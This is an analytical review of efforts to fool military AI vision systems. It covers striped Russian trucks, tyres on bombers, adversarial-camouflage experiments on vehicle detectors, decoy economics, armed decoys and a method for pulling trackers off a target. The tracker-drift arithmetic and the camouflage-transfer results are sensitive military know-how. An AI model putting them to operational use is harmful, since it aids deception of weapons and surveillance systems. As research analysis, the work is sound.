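In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white markings began circulating on social media. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, relayed a 30 May report about a striped KamAZ. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on KamAZ and Ural trucks: roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. The white may be painted over black, the standard dark green, or some of each.

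RFE/RL reported that Ukraine was stepping up drone strikes on supply vehicles, including trucks, up to 200 km behind the lines. Some of these strikes use the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. Its operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it on its own.

The markings resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Wilkinson wanted submarine crews to misjudge a ship's course and speed. This was closer to displacement than to hiding, because the crews could still tell that they were looking at a ship. The markings on the trucks are apparently meant to prevent recognition.

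Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that if such patterns were missing from a drone's data, "they would certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector". He also said that developers must keep military target categories narrow, so that a detector trained to find military buses does not label school buses as military too. Narrow categories also make camouflage easier, because a vehicle with an altered appearance is more likely to fall outside them.

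Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed that the paint may work better than many people realise, because it makes the trucks look unlike the images the software was trained on. A person can easily see through the disguise, he said, but developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint, and the software would need retraining again. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, said that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting. He gave no specifics, but added that a human always authorises the strikes.

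A paint scheme is short-lived because it works only while it is missing from the detector's training data, and every drone that films a striped truck supplies an image that could be added. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix for a deceived model takes days to weeks and distributing it as software takes hours. They describe the time needed to notice the problem as "highly variable", since it depends on luck and on how often people check. Missed trucks don't appear in the list of detections, so the paint may last longest if nobody thinks to look for it, which is less likely when photographs of it are all over social media.

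Stripes may be worse than plain green once the software has learned the pattern. Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to search for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But the researcher Branka Marijan warns in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report, that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

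Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes "in any way", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He had an interest in saying so and gave no figures. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 also doubted that the paint would affect modern software. His view is slightly stronger evidence because it goes against his side's interest.

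A proper test of the stripes would show the same detector plain and striped trucks on the same roads and compare the miss rates. Footage of burning striped trucks can't settle the matter, because strike videos leave out the trucks that drones failed to detect. A truck's survival doesn't prove anything either if no drone ever filmed it. The test would also need thermal cameras, which some Ukrainian drones reportedly carry. Marijan expects the stripes to offer very little protection if the drone relies mainly on heat. The random patterns in Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' renders had a 20 percent success rate, but that result is a poor substitute for such a test because the colours, viewing angle and detectors were all different.

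### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. Around August 2023, old tyres began to appear on the wings and bodies of its bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows them on a Tu-95MS at Engels-2 air base. The War Zone suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's picture with a stored image of the target.

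In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of the theory. Moore's remark supports the claim that tyres can disrupt recognition, but she gave no error rate, named no models and did not say whether the tyres had caused any missile to miss.

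Tyres and stripes both make an object unfamiliar, and neither requires knowledge of the deployer's software. Crews have more freedom with tyres, because a parked bomber does not have to look normal to passing drivers or keep its windows clear.

### Camouflage in edited photographs

The most impressive recent results for optimised camouflage come from digital tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, adapts an image generator to repaint vehicles in existing photographs. The generator has to preserve the vehicle's shape, lower a detector's score and match the vehicle to its setting. One version makes the vehicle look like its immediate surroundings, while the other makes it look like something common in that kind of scene, such as grass beside a motorway, so that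 the same paint could work in many places.

The researchers used 400 test photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and 728 aerial pictures of part of New Zealand from the LINZ dataset. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more vehicles and falls when it makes more false reports. The last column below gives the score against camouflage they had optimised on the other detector in the table.

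| Pictures and detector | Original | Matched to surroundings | Matched to scene | Optimised on the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 | 11.4 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 33.7 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 15.0 | 16.6 | 38.5 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 19.2 | 12.5 | 40.0 |

The camouflage was usually less effective against detectors other than the one it was optimised on, but their scores remained far below those for the original photographs. On the aerial pictures, camouflage optimised on ViTDet worked better against Faster R-CNN than camouflage optimised on Faster R-CNN itself. Two further detectors not used in the search scored between 19 and 40.

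Matching the vehicle to its setting lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only about 20 points, and optimising the pattern against the detector lowered it by about 50 more. When Fang and colleagues left out the part of the search that targets the detector, Faster R-CNN still scored 67 and 65 on the two versions of the COCO pictures, compared with 15 and 17 for the full method.

The camera that took the aerial pictures recorded 12.5 cm of ground per pixel, but the researchers enlarged each crop from 112 to 512 pixels across before editing it. The new paint can therefore contain details about 3 cm wide, which the camera could not have resolved. On a real aircraft, that camera might record the pattern only as a blur.

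Fang and colleagues also ran a small physical test. They projected camouflage onto 18 cm 3D-printed vehicle models in a nearly dark room and photographed them with a phone. Faster R-CNN's score fell below the chosen threshold in all 15 cases. But the thresholds were high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others, and some scores may have been as high as 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector might have detected some of the vehicles. The test also provides little evidence about other viewing angles, because the phone was close to the projector.

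### A real car

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size car in adversarial camouflage, which few researchers can afford to do. They took a pattern that an earlier search had optimised against YOLOv3 for a different make of car, adapted it to a Peugeot 307 and printed it on matte film. They took 394 pictures of the car outdoors, some before wrapping it and some after, from all sides, at two distances and from a rooftop.

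In simulation, the pattern had raised the share of cars that YOLOv5 missed from 28.8 to 59.5 percent. On the real Peugeot, the share rose from 3.9 to 17.0 percent. Adjusted for these different starting points, the pattern hid 43 percent of otherwise detectable cars in simulation and 14 percent outdoors, a drop of about two thirds. For RT-DETR, a more recent detector design, the figure fell from 58 to 2.5 percent.

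| Detector | Missed without pattern | Missed with pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| YOLO11 | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| RT-DETR | 0% | 2.5% |
| SSD | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 10.4% |

Two detectors missed the car less often with the pattern on. The two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, so light and camera position changed as well as the paint. Changes of two or three points in either direction may therefore not be due to the pattern. The evidence of an effect is clear only for YOLOv5 and perhaps YOLOv8, both of which are related to the model that the pattern was optimised against.

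The researchers attribute the loss to several steps in transferring the pattern from a computer to a real car. Fitting it to another car stretched and cropped it. Enlarging it from a design for a 1:24 model blurred it, and printing and daylight changed its colours. Detectors could also recognise the car by its uncovered windows, wheels and headlights. As evening came and the fine detail faded, YOLOv5's miss rate was only 7.6 percent. Scale models were a poor guide to how the pattern would perform on a full-size car, since YOLOv5 missed the model car less often with the pattern (20 percent) than without it (32 percent).

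The camouflage did better in photographs taken from above. In a set of 26 drone photographs, which mostly showed the covered roof, various detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. Di and colleagues describe these as striking examples and give no miss rate for them, so it is unclear how often this happened. This is still the most important result for drones, and researchers should repeat the test with more photographs and record the altitude.

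### Two earlier sceptical studies

Zhang and colleagues at RAND had already found a gap between digital and physical results. They attached printed patches to a Jeep and had a drone film it from up to 400 feet (about 120 m) as it drove through high desert and dense foliage. They gave the attacker full knowledge of all three detectors. The patches reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but outdoors they disrupted it only at low altitude, and above about 100 feet (30 m) the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers concluded that patches might have to be as large as football fields to work at long range, and that such camouflage was not feasible for moving vehicles.

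They also argued that if a pattern works in 99 percent of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second will still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough for clever software to track it. This argument is stronger for long surveillance than for a strike. A truck at 60 km/h covers 55 m in 3.3 seconds, and a drone with ten seconds left would get about three detections. A tracker that needs detections in five successive frames would almost never lock on. The calculation also treats frames as independent, which is as unrealistic here as it was for the bush mistaken for a tank.

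Van Etten's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* raised a different doubt, that the patches themselves may be easy to detect. Van Etten pasted ten published patches into satellite pictures and trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 test pictures it achieved an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The result shows that a deployer can easily find a pattern it already knows, which is also a weakness of zebra stripes. But the test used the same ten patches as the training, so a deployer might still miss a new one.

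Later work weakens some of these objections. Patterns now cover whole vehicles, and those of Yeghiazaryan and colleagues lost only six points when limited to coarse 15 cm blocks, in the kind of render that shows a car as a few dozen pixels. RAND's football-field comparison therefore looks too pessimistic, at least in simulation. Covering a moving vehicle is feasible, since Di and colleagues wrapped one and Russian crews have painted several. Fang and colleagues' vehicles, which blend into the scene, would also be harder to spot than Van Etten's garish patches. But the one full-size trial is largely consistent with RAND's main conclusion that academic results exaggerate the danger on a battlefield.

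### Unknown models and human eyes

An attacker rarely knows which model an enemy drone uses. Experiments differ on how much this protects the drone's deployer. In digital tests, attacks lose surprisingly little of their effect on an unknown model, as the RAND classifier and the edited photographs show. The loss seems to be much larger with real objects. Of the 30 combinations of sign and pattern tested on commercial cars in the previous section, 28 failed, and on the Peugeot the effect shrank steadily from YOLOv5 to YOLO11. Physical losses and imperfect transfer also compound. If a pattern keeps a third of its effect outdoors and half of that on an unfamiliar model, only a sixth is left.

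However, an adversary may be able to recover the detector's software from a crashed drone, as the unencrypted computer from the drone at Zaporizhzhia shows. With a captured model, it could test patterns privately until one worked. The deployer can then update the model, making the captured knowledge out of date. An adversary without such knowledge would probably do better to hide its vehicles or cheaply make them look unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective than optimised patterns.

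The objection about human observers is stronger against stripes than against camouflage that blends in. Newdick notes that the painted trucks are far more conspicuous than green ones, so the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see them, even through a camera. Its value depends on how much of the searching is done by software rather than people. For example, if stripes lowered the chance that software detects a truck from 80 to 50 percent but raised the chance that a person does from 30 to 60 percent, the paint would help only when software did more than half of the searching.

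Researchers are trying to escape this trade-off. *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), presented at AAAI, a major AI conference, describes a method that searches for patterns that both deceive a detector and look natural. A separate model rates how natural they look, having been trained on preferences from multimodal AI models as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers report a better balance between the two aims than earlier methods achieved, including in real-world scenes.

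Fang and colleagues showed participants three versions of a vehicle and asked which best matched a reference area. Participants chose the team's camouflage 53 percent of the time when it imitated the surroundings and 85 percent when it imitated an object from the scene. This shows that the camouflage looks better than the alternatives, but not that a soldier would overlook the vehicle, because participants knew where it was and had unlimited time to compare the pictures. A more useful test would be to show drone operators a few seconds of video and ask whether they had seen anything.

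Operators may also see less and less of the raw video. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the Radionavigation Laboratory, which Humphreys directs, notes that people still fly the drones but that AI will soon take on more of the work. With a drone like the Hornet, one person could oversee several aircraft and look closely only at what the software flags. That person might recognise a striped truck at once, but would not look closely at it unless the software flagged it.

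## Decoys: making a system see targets that are not there

A decoy leads a detector to give a high score to something that isn't a truck, whereas camouflage lowers the score of a real one. In a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land forces, Robitaille (2025) cites the US military's definition of a decoy as an imitation of a person, object or phenomenon, meant to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation. An adversary may therefore use a decoy to fool a sensor and its software, the people who judge the results, or both.

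Any decoy that deceives software is an adversarial example in the broad sense of something made to cause an error. A good decoy copies the features that rightly identify the target, such as a tank's outline, gun and warm engine, so a detector that reports it as a tank is working as its developers intended. A pattern optimised against a model instead exploits features that should not matter, such as a patch of odd colours on a roof.

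This makes a decoy easier to use than an optimised pattern, because the adversary does not need to know which model the deployer uses. Any detector trained to find tanks will tend to respond to something that looks like one. The weakness is also harder to repair. Developers can train a detector to ignore a strange patch and lose nothing, but if they train it to ignore tank-shaped objects, it will miss real tanks. To exclude decoys, they need a difference between the real tank and the copy that the sensor can record.

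Bayes' rule shows what happens when there is no such difference. Let $x$ be what the sensor records. The odds that the object is real are

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid x)}{P(\text{decoy}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{real})}{P(x\mid \text{decoy})}\times\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{decoy})}$$

If real tanks and decoys produce the same recordings equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the recording does not help tell them apart. In a field with 10 tanks and 40 such decoys, the chance that a given object is a real tank stays at 20 percent, however good the software is.

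### What a decoy has to imitate

A decoy meant to fool a camera needs the right shape, proportions, colours and shadow. The more detail the camera records, the more precise the decoy must be. If each pixel covers 1 m of the scene at a distance of 1 km, a fighter aircraft 15 m long is 15 pixels long, and a badly made engine intake 1 m wide is a single pixel. At 100 m the same intake is ten pixels wide and the fault may be obvious, but a drone flying at 100 km/h covers those last 100 m in 3.6 seconds.

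A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which depends mostly on temperature. After a drive, a vehicle's engine and exhaust are hotter than its hull, and this pattern changes while the vehicle is parked. Some inflatable decoys contain a heater, but Robitaille notes that the heat from decoys is often not consistent or dynamic enough to deceive advanced sensors. A heater that runs at one setting all day poorly reproduces the way a steel hull warms in the sun and cools after dark.

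A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. The strength of the echo depends on shape and material as well as size, so a small reflector can return as strong an echo as a much larger aircraft. Sutton's *Deceptively Simple* describes a Ukrainian decoy drone with a reflector inside a plastic body that radio waves pass through. Russia's Parodiya ("parody") decoy carries a Luneburg lens, a ball that sends radio waves back towards their source. Such a reflector is enough to deceive a radar that shows each aircraft as a point. Against an imaging radar, which records how the echo varies across an object, the decoy must also return echoes from the right places. Each added sensor makes deception harder because the decoy must reproduce more of the target's features, such as the heat of an engine, which a flat painting lacks, or the shape of a turret, which a radar reflector lacks.

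Behaviour is harder to imitate than appearance because it has to be right for hours or days. Real vehicles arrive, leave tracks, take on fuel and move away after firing. If one observer misses a flaw in a decoy's appearance, the next may miss it too, but a decoy that never moves looks more suspicious with each visit. A decoy must also stand in a plausible place. During the 1999 Kosovo war, according to Robitaille, the Serbian army put some inflatable bridges where there were no roads.

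*False Targets, Real Survivability* (Alexander and Burlison, 2026) describes how Ukraine's Patriot air-defence units make their decoys convincing. A team stays near the decoy and moves the fake radar and launchers around. After a strike, people tend to the wreckage as if it were real, which leads the Russians to believe wrongly that they hit a Patriot. The real units also limit their radio and radar emissions so that a silent decoy does not stand out. Machines can also provide some of the movement. Robitaille mentions robotic decoys that move like combat vehicles, and Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that a Chinese company advertised inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

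How realistic a decoy must be depends on how it is observed. A scout drone may return several times a day, so analysts can compare its pictures. A strike drone that selects its own target may have only a few seconds of video, in which a parked tank and an inflatable one behave the same way.

### Dummies for pilots and dummies for software

A Russian video shows a drone closing in on a Ukrainian decoy, an inflatable M270 rocket launcher. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* reports that its designer, Viktor Talanov, started out making sports equipment and bouncy castles. Most of his decoys inflate in minutes, and they contain a heat source. He argues that they are useful even when a drone operator suspects a fake, because doubt takes up the operator's time, especially if the decoy has moved since the last visit.

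In January 2026 a Russian BM-35 drone hit what looked like an F-16 fighter near Kropyvnytskyi, about 200 km behind the front. Axe (2026), in *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine*, points out that the air intake was the wrong shape and the wings drooped. Rubicon, the Russian unit that flew the drone, admitted that the aircraft was fake. Axe describes the BM-35 as a first-person-view drone, so the strike is probably evidence of how human pilots, rather than autonomous systems, respond to decoys. The faults were clearly visible in the drone's video, but the pilot either noticed them too late or thought the target worth the risk.

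Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said the aircraft that Russia painted on its airfields were probably meant to draw Ukrainian attack drones with simple cameras that recognise the shapes of aircraft (Business Insider, *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*, 2024). Although a painting can have the right outline from directly above, it has no height and casts no shadow. People found the paintings in satellite photographs, but a decoy that an analyst can identify with enough time may still fool a simple recognition program. Bronk was inferring the purpose, and he cited no case of a drone hitting a painting.

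The Defense One article also describes a Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side set up decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys, which revealed the positions of its own guns. It had lost more than half of its fire units by the time exercise control called a halt. The account comes from the winning commander in a staged exercise, and it does not distinguish the software's errors from those of the officers who used it.

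An adversary can also use a fake image instead of a physical decoy. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses synthetic pictures of HIMARS rocket launchers that could mislead an opponent about where the launchers are and how many exist. A drone's camera would still record empty ground at the supposed location, but the picture could lead an analyst to send the drone there.

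AI-generated images have also made it harder to tell when decoys have worked. In March 2026 a picture circulated that appeared to show a bomb crater on an Iranian airfield where US aircraft had hit a painted aircraft. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, reports that several fact-checking organisations judged the picture to be AI-generated, and that a detection tool found a Google model's hidden watermark in it. Another case from the same war is unresolved. Israel's military released grainy infrared footage of a strike on what it called an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter, but critics said the target was a painting. According to NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?*, others thought the movement of the smoke suggested a real target. Dark and light paint warm differently in the sun, so even a flat picture can show up in infrared, and the outline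 alone doesn't show whether the helicopter was real.

### Unarmed drones among armed ones

Airborne decoys can fly with the weapons they protect. The Associated Press's November 2024 investigation, *Operation False Target*, traced Russia's decoy drones to a factory in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone, about 1,000 km east of Moscow. A person familiar with Russian drone production said that in late 2022 Russia devised a plan to fly armed Shahed drones, which are of Iranian design, among dozens of unarmed ones, some stuffed with rags or foam. The two kinds look alike on radar, and workers sometimes attach a silver-painted foam ball to make a drone appear larger. A Ukrainian soldier who shoots them down said that crews find out only afterwards which kind they have hit.

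According to the same person, the plant made about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day, and each armed drone cost an estimated $50,000. At that rate, it would have made 1,550 drones in October 2024, including 1,240 decoys. The Associated Press counted at least 1,889 drones launched that month. If Russia launched all the new decoys in October, they made up about 66 percent of the drones counted. This fits the estimate by the same person and the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhii Beskrestnov that more than half the drones were unarmed. The production figures come from one anonymous source.

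The investigation also found that fewer than 6 percent of the drones had hit a discernible target since the end of July. That figure understates the danger from the armed drones. If two thirds of the drones were decoys and only armed drones hit targets, as many as 18 percent of the armed drones may have hit one. The decoys also draw fire before faster missiles arrive, and one type carries a live camera that helps Russia locate the air defences.

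Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said that each drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. If decoys match the armed drones in all three, defenders can't tell them apart on radar, and better software would not help much. Any drone could be armed, so the defenders try to jam or shoot down all of them.

Ukraine uses the same method in its own raids. It has American air-launched decoys that resemble miniature cruise missiles and fly about 930 km, but Sutton notes that needing an aircraft to carry them makes them expensive to use and limits how many can fly at once. Plastic drones with reflectors are a cheaper alternative. Russia earlier tried balloons with radar reflectors, but they do not seem to have worked. Balloons drift with the wind, so their motion may have given them away.

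Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia has also fitted mock R-60 air-to-air missiles to some Shaheds. The first Shahed with a real R-60 had appeared in late 2025. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the mock missiles were meant to intimidate aircrews and attract interceptor units, all of which would want to destroy such an "important" target. Software that labels the drone a Shahed is still correct, because the mock missile misrepresents how dangerous the drone is to aircraft. This deceives the people who decide what to attack first, and would deceive software only if the software also ranked its targets.

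### How many strikes decoys absorb

Let $T$ be the number of real targets and $D$ the number of decoys. A system accepts a share $a$ of the real targets and a share $b$ of the decoys as worth a strike. The share of strikes that go to real targets is

$$\frac{aT}{aT+bD}$$

The table assumes 10 real targets and 40 decoys, the ratio reported from Alabuga, and one strike on each object the system accepts as a target. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, puts the cost of Russia's Lancet drone at $30,000 to $35,000, and the table uses the lower figure for each munition.

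| Real targets accepted | Decoys accepted | Strikes on real targets | Strikes on decoys | Useful strikes | Munitions cost per real target struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 36 | 20% | $150,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 9 | 20 | 31% | $97,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 4 | 69% | $43,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 4 | 56% | $54,000 |

In the first row, the system can't tell decoys from targets, so the proportion of useful strikes depends only on the mix of decoys and targets in the field. A system that accepts half the decoys wastes 20 of its 29 strikes. If it accepts only 10 percent of them, the proportion of useful strikes rises from 31 to 69 percent. But if the deployer achieves this by raising the detector's threshold, the system will probably miss more real targets too. In the last row, it misses half of them.

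The odds that a strike is useful are $(a/b)\times(T/D)$, so an adversary who can afford enough decoys can cancel any improvement in recognition. If a better detector accepts decoys at a fifth of the old rate, the adversary can restore the old odds by putting out five times as many. With 200 decoys and an acceptance rate of 10 percent, 20 strikes are wasted again and the useful share falls back to 31 percent.

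Inflatable decoys cost up to about $10,000, according to the Centre for Air Power Studies (2024), an Indian think tank. Most decoy tanks weigh less than 100 kg, and soldiers can set one up within ten minutes. A Lancet that destroys a $10,000 inflatable costs the deployer three times what the adversary loses. In the second row of the table, the deployer wastes $600,000 in munitions and the adversary loses $200,000 in decoys. In the third row, the deployer wastes only $120,000, while the adversary has paid $400,000 for all 40 decoys. Counting only wasted munitions, those decoys have not yet paid for themselves, but 36 are still usable.

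Whether a decoy pays for itself depends heavily on its price and the price of the weapon used against it. Robitaille puts conventional decoys at €30,000 to €150,000, and at the upper end one decoy costs more than four Lancets. The American-made Hornet drone reportedly costs $6,000, less than the more expensive inflatables, so an adversary that lost one of those decoys to a Hornet would lose more money than the attacker. As strike drones get cheaper, decoys must get cheaper too if they are to cost less than the munitions they waste. Robitaille quotes a rule from Hémez's *To Survive, Deceive* (2021) that a decoy must cost less than the equipment it simulates and take less effort to set up than the enemy spends on detecting or destroying it. Sutton observes that many decoy aircraft cost almost as much as real ones, in which case an army could simply buy more real aircraft.

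The main benefit of decoys may be the real targets they save, rather than the munitions they waste. Suppose the attacker has only ten munitions that day, and each one destroys what it hits. Without decoys, nine of the ten real targets are lost. With 40 decoys, half of which the system accepts as targets, ten strikes spread at random over the accepted objects hit about three real targets. The decoys therefore save about six vehicles, and a single vehicle may be worth more than all the decoys together.

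### Can recognition software see through decoys?

CSIS argues that onboard software can counter decoys because it does not tire and can detect subtle differences that people miss. This is plausible for flaws in a decoy that the camera records. With enough labelled examples, a detector could learn that the wings of a fake F-16 droop. But CSIS also says that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models to keep up with new decoys. Without error rates, nobody can place the software in the table above.

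Other evidence suggests that CSIS's claim was too strong for the equipment of that time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that drones with machine vision still relied on people to distinguish targets. Recognition has improved since, but *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) still describes recognising military vehicles as a considerable challenge, because models trained on civilian pictures often do poorly on military ones. A model that struggles to recognise real tanks is unlikely to separate them reliably from good copies. In air defence, iHLS's *Decoy Drones Beware* reports that Chinese researchers are combining radar with machine learning to tell decoys from real targets, though it describes an aim more than a result.

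Alexander and Burlison, two US air-defence officers writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argue that imperfect decoys are good enough. Ukrainian crews make them from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap, expendable scout drones with low-resolution video, so decoys need less detail. Someone reviewing the footage may spot the fake, but by then the real unit has had time to fire or move. The officers want American air-defence commanders to have the materials, training and authority to use such decoys. They concede that fooling some opponents will take much better ones.

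Their main evidence is the number of Patriot systems Russia claims to have destroyed. Russian officials claimed at least five by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received seven batteries by October 2025 and still had some in operation. If the claims refer to whole batteries, at least three of the ten must be false, and probably more. The officers treat this as proof that decoys work, but Russian officials could also have exaggerated, counted one launcher as a whole system or mistaken damage for destruction. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* makes a similar argument, with the same weakness, from Russia's claims to have destroyed more HIMARS launchers than Ukraine had received.

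Individual cases are more convincing. In July 2024 Russia published a video of an Iskander-M ballistic missile striking what it said were two Patriot launchers and a radar near Yuzhne. The Kyiv Post reported that Ukraine's air force commander said they were decoys. The two sides dispute what was hit, whereas in the F-16 case even the attackers admitted their mistake.

Older trials had better controls. According to a field manual that Robitaille quotes, US military studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that camouflage, concealment and deception greatly reduced attacks on the correct targets, particularly when the plan included decoys. In a NATO exercise in 1987, a decoy with a visual and a thermal signature misled a helicopter pilot from only 200 m away. But these trials predate modern recognition software, so they support the case for decoys against human crews but provide little evidence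 about how well decoys work against automated detectors.

Crude decoys are least likely to work against systems with good sensors. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and Russia increasingly using advanced tank decoys*, which summarises a Forbes report, says that wood and canvas dummies can deceive reconnaissance drones but that modern imaging detects them easily. These claims may both be right, because they concern different sensors. Low-resolution video does not record the details that would expose a dummy, so neither a person nor software can see them, and retraining the software cannot restore them.

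RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* describes "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate many decoys, fake radio traffic and real troop movements to confuse an opponent. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the report, gives two reasons why even very capable AI might fail to see through such a scheme. The first is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is the weaker reason, since an NP-hard problem can still be manageable in most practical cases. The second is that AI cannot analyse information it does not have. This limit applies however fast AI improves, as long as the adversary can hide the information that would reveal the deception. A deployer can still send a drone closer or use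 a better camera, but each extra look takes time and exposes the drone to fire.

### Real weapons disguised as decoys

Once a defender can recognise decoys and begins to ignore them, the adversary can put a warhead in one. Let $p$ be the chance that an object which looks like a decoy is armed, $L$ the loss if an armed one gets through, and $c$ the cost of shooting it down. Shooting is worthwhile on average when

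$$pL > c$$

Suppose an armed drone would cause $1 million in damage and an interceptor costs $10,000. The defender should then fire at apparent decoys if more than one in a hundred is armed. By arming only a few decoys, the adversary can therefore make all of them worth shooting at again, and the defender gains much less from being able to tell decoys from armed drones.

Russia's Gerbera drone was designed as a cheap decoy to overwhelm and confuse Ukraine's air defences, but some now carry warheads. *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia's Gerbera now flies* (Zoria, 2026) describes photographs of a larger version, the Gerbera-2, with a 10 kg warhead and a separate soft tank of incendiary mixture. Two weeks later, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of recovered wreckage that put the warhead at 25 kg and the range at 1,200 km, according to *Russia adapts decoy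 drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026). The drones may have carried different loads. Both warheads are well below the 50 kg that a Shahed usually carries, but either is enough to endanger crews who might have let the drone pass as a decoy.

None of this shows that Russia armed the Gerbera to disguise a weapon. The intelligence agency describes the Gerbera-2 as a light attack drone whose range may mean it is intended for targets beyond Ukraine, and says that one with a warhead was found on Poland's Baltic coast in mid-September. The Gerbera-2 is also bigger than the original, so some sensors might distinguish the two. NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) reports that the 433 drones Russia launched overnight into 1 November 2026 included Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiya decoys. Whatever Russia's motive, a crew that correctly identified one of them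 as a Gerbera could not assume that it was harmless.

The same trick could work against a drone that selects its own targets on the ground. If its software rejects tanks with cold engines as probable inflatables, it may also reject a real tank that has stood overnight with its engine off. An adversary could exploit any rule that screens out decoys by making real targets look like the decoys it rejects, so the deployer has to judge how easily the adversary could do this.

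## Misleading trackers, radar and models that read signs

Camouflage and decoys mostly work before a system has selected a target. Once a pilot has switched on a lock-on module to follow a truck, for example, the software mainly estimates where the truck has moved since the last frame. An adversary can then push that estimate off the truck a little at a time without changing how the truck looks.

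### How errors add up

A plain detector starts afresh with every frame, so a mistake in one frame does not affect the next. A tracker carries its estimate forward. In a simple version, it predicts the target's position $\hat{x}_t^-$ in frame $t$, takes a measurement $z_t$ and corrects the prediction:

$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_t^- + K\,(z_t - \hat{x}_t^-)$$

The number $K$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the measurement gets. Many trackers also reject any measurement that falls outside a region around the prediction, called a gate. The gate stops the tracker from jumping to another truck across the road, but it does not reject a false measurement that stays just inside it.

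Suppose the truck is parked, the tracker predicts that it will stay still, the gate extends 10 pixels from the prediction and $K$ is 0.5. If the false measurement is always 8 pixels to the right of the prediction, the tracker accepts it every time and the estimate moves 4 pixels per frame. At 30 frames a second, the estimate moves 120 pixels each second, nearly a fifth of the width of a 640-pixel picture. After a few frames the real truck is outside the gate, so the tracker rejects the correct measurement.

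### The umbrella that pulls a drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person at a constant distance, a common feature of consumer models that some police forces also use. The user selects the person in one frame, and the software keeps that image as a template. In each later frame, a neural network proposes several boxes that might contain the person, and the software picks the one with the highest confidence. The flight controller then moves the drone to keep that box centred and at its original size.

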